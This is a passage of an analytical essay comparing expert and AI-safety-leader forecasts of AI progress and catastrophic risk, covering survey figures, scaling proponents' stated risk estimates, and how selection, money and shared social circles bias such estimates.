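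The panel's 23% figure for rapid progress can't be used as a probability in the calculation. An earlier report from the panel seemed to present it as one, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, as corrected, reports that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert who was 70% sure of slow progress might expect almost nobody to choose the rapid scenario, or might expect many colleagues to choose it wrongly.

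The panel's capability forecasts have been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in spring 2026 expected the best model at the end of the year to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability on METR's measure. Naam extrapolates from METR's data that the best models had reached 26.7 hours by September. Even if his estimate is several times too high, progress was much faster than the experts expected.

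Forecasts about mathematics were also cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI only about a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 81%. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. One is the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026, as Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. An expert who thinks rapid progress makes AI more dangerous should now estimate a higher risk than in the spring, unless they have also seen reassuring evidence.

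### AI safety leaders in 2026

A survey from February 2026 collected estimates of both AGI timelines and risk from 59 people attending a summit on existential risk. The organisers describe them as leaders and key thinkers in the field. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with estimates ranging from 5% to 95%.

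Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation between date and risk was only −0.25. With 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero. A correlation of −0.25 would mean that differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. A respondent whose date was one standard deviation earlier than average would typically give a risk estimate about six percentage points higher.

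The link between expecting AGI early and expecting high risk may be stronger in the wider population than among the respondents. Every respondent put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 50% or more, and a correlation tends to shrink when everyone has similar timelines. Some people may also have joined the field because AGI seemed close, and others because it seemed very dangerous whenever it came. Those who expected AGI late would then have joined only if they thought the risk was high, which would partly hide the link.

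Several respondents treated extinction and disempowerment very differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. This distinction could explain part of the gap between the leaders' 25% and the expert panel's 10% in the rapid scenario, because the panel counted only deaths.

### What scaling proponents have said

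Some of the most influential people who expected scaling to work have also commented on the risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's superalignment team, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* summarises part of Aschenbrenner's argument, that the leap from GPT-2, which could sometimes produce a few coherent sentences, to GPT-4, which did well in high-school exams, was not a one-off.

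| Person and date | Event | Number | Main reason for concern | Later position |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation | 10–25% | Faults in the AI, misuse, conflict or a society that cannot cope | 25% in September 2025 that things go really badly |
| Altman, January 2023 | "Lights out for all of us" as the worst case | None | Accidental misuse in the near term, misaligned superintelligence later | Wrote in June 2025 that takeoff had begun and had so far been gentle |
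| Leike, 2023 | Doom, without a precise definition | 10–90% | People may be unable to check the work of superhuman AI | Reassured about current models by January 2026, but not about superintelligence |
| Kokotajlo, June 2024 | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | 70% | Companies race to build AGI that they cannot control | Moved his dates later, then much earlier in 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | People lose control of superintelligence | None | AI research could speed up so much that alignment cannot keep pace | Became an investor in AGI |

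People who accept the scaling hypothesis can still disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. Amodei and Kokotajlo both thought that AGI could arrive within a few years, but Amodei put the risk at 25% and Kokotajlo at 70%, which is seven times the odds. A difference in timelines can't explain much of that gap. It more likely comes from how much they trust AI companies to behave responsibly. Kokotajlo left OpenAI after losing confidence that it would, while Amodei runs a company founded on the idea that a careful developer can make the outcome better.

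People who reject scaling disagree even more about the risk of catastrophe. Field cites an estimate of under 1% from LeCun, while Byrnes, who expects a very different kind of AI to replace language models, has given 90%.

Later evidence has changed the proponents' numbers little. Amodei's 2025 figure was at the top of his 2023 range, though the two statements described somewhat different events. Such a small change is reasonable if he had already expected models to improve about as much as they did. Kokotajlo has moved his dates by years in both directions, but his overall risk estimate was already 70%, which left little room for a large increase when the dates moved earlier. Leike changed his mind because of how models behaved, not how capable they became. Altman took smooth progress as a good sign, which fits his argument for an early and slow takeoff.

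These figures are also less comparable than they look in a single column. None of the five statements gives a clear deadline, so they are closer to estimates that a catastrophe will ever happen than to the surveys' estimates that one will happen by 2100. Amodei's estimate includes misuse and social breakdown. Leike's range runs from 10% to 90%, so it excludes only high confidence that a catastrophe will or won't happen.

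### Selection, money and shared circles

All these samples are selective, and the effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a question adapted from one AI Impacts had put to researchers. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The wording and date also differed, but people who attend an event about AI risk or a summit about existential risk are presumably more worried than most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not measure how divided experts are in general.

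Financial interests can lead people to overstate or understate the risk of catastrophe. Amodei and Altman lead companies that need investors to believe in scaling. If they warn that AI could end civilisation, they also signal to investors that the technology is powerful, but they may bring about regulation their companies dislike. Aschenbrenner's investments do well if other people come to share his forecasts.

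Sceptics of scaling have interests as well. In the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, 73% worked in academia, where few people can afford to train the largest models. The strongest correlation between answers in different parts of the survey (0.43) was between the views that the field focuses too much on scale and that private firms have too much influence. Some of the doubt about scaling may therefore have come from resentment of the companies that could afford it.

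People in the same social circle also influence one another. A commenter on the survey of safety leaders complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views, given them memos by prominent members of the group and then polled them. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were most prominent and that many of them had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. But the respondents would still have read many of the same authors for years.

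Shared influences make a large group less informative than it looks. If the errors in any two people's estimates have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* estimates is only as reliable as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 59 people and an invented correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five. The worried people and sceptics in the 2023 study seem to have known how much they relied on others. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds.
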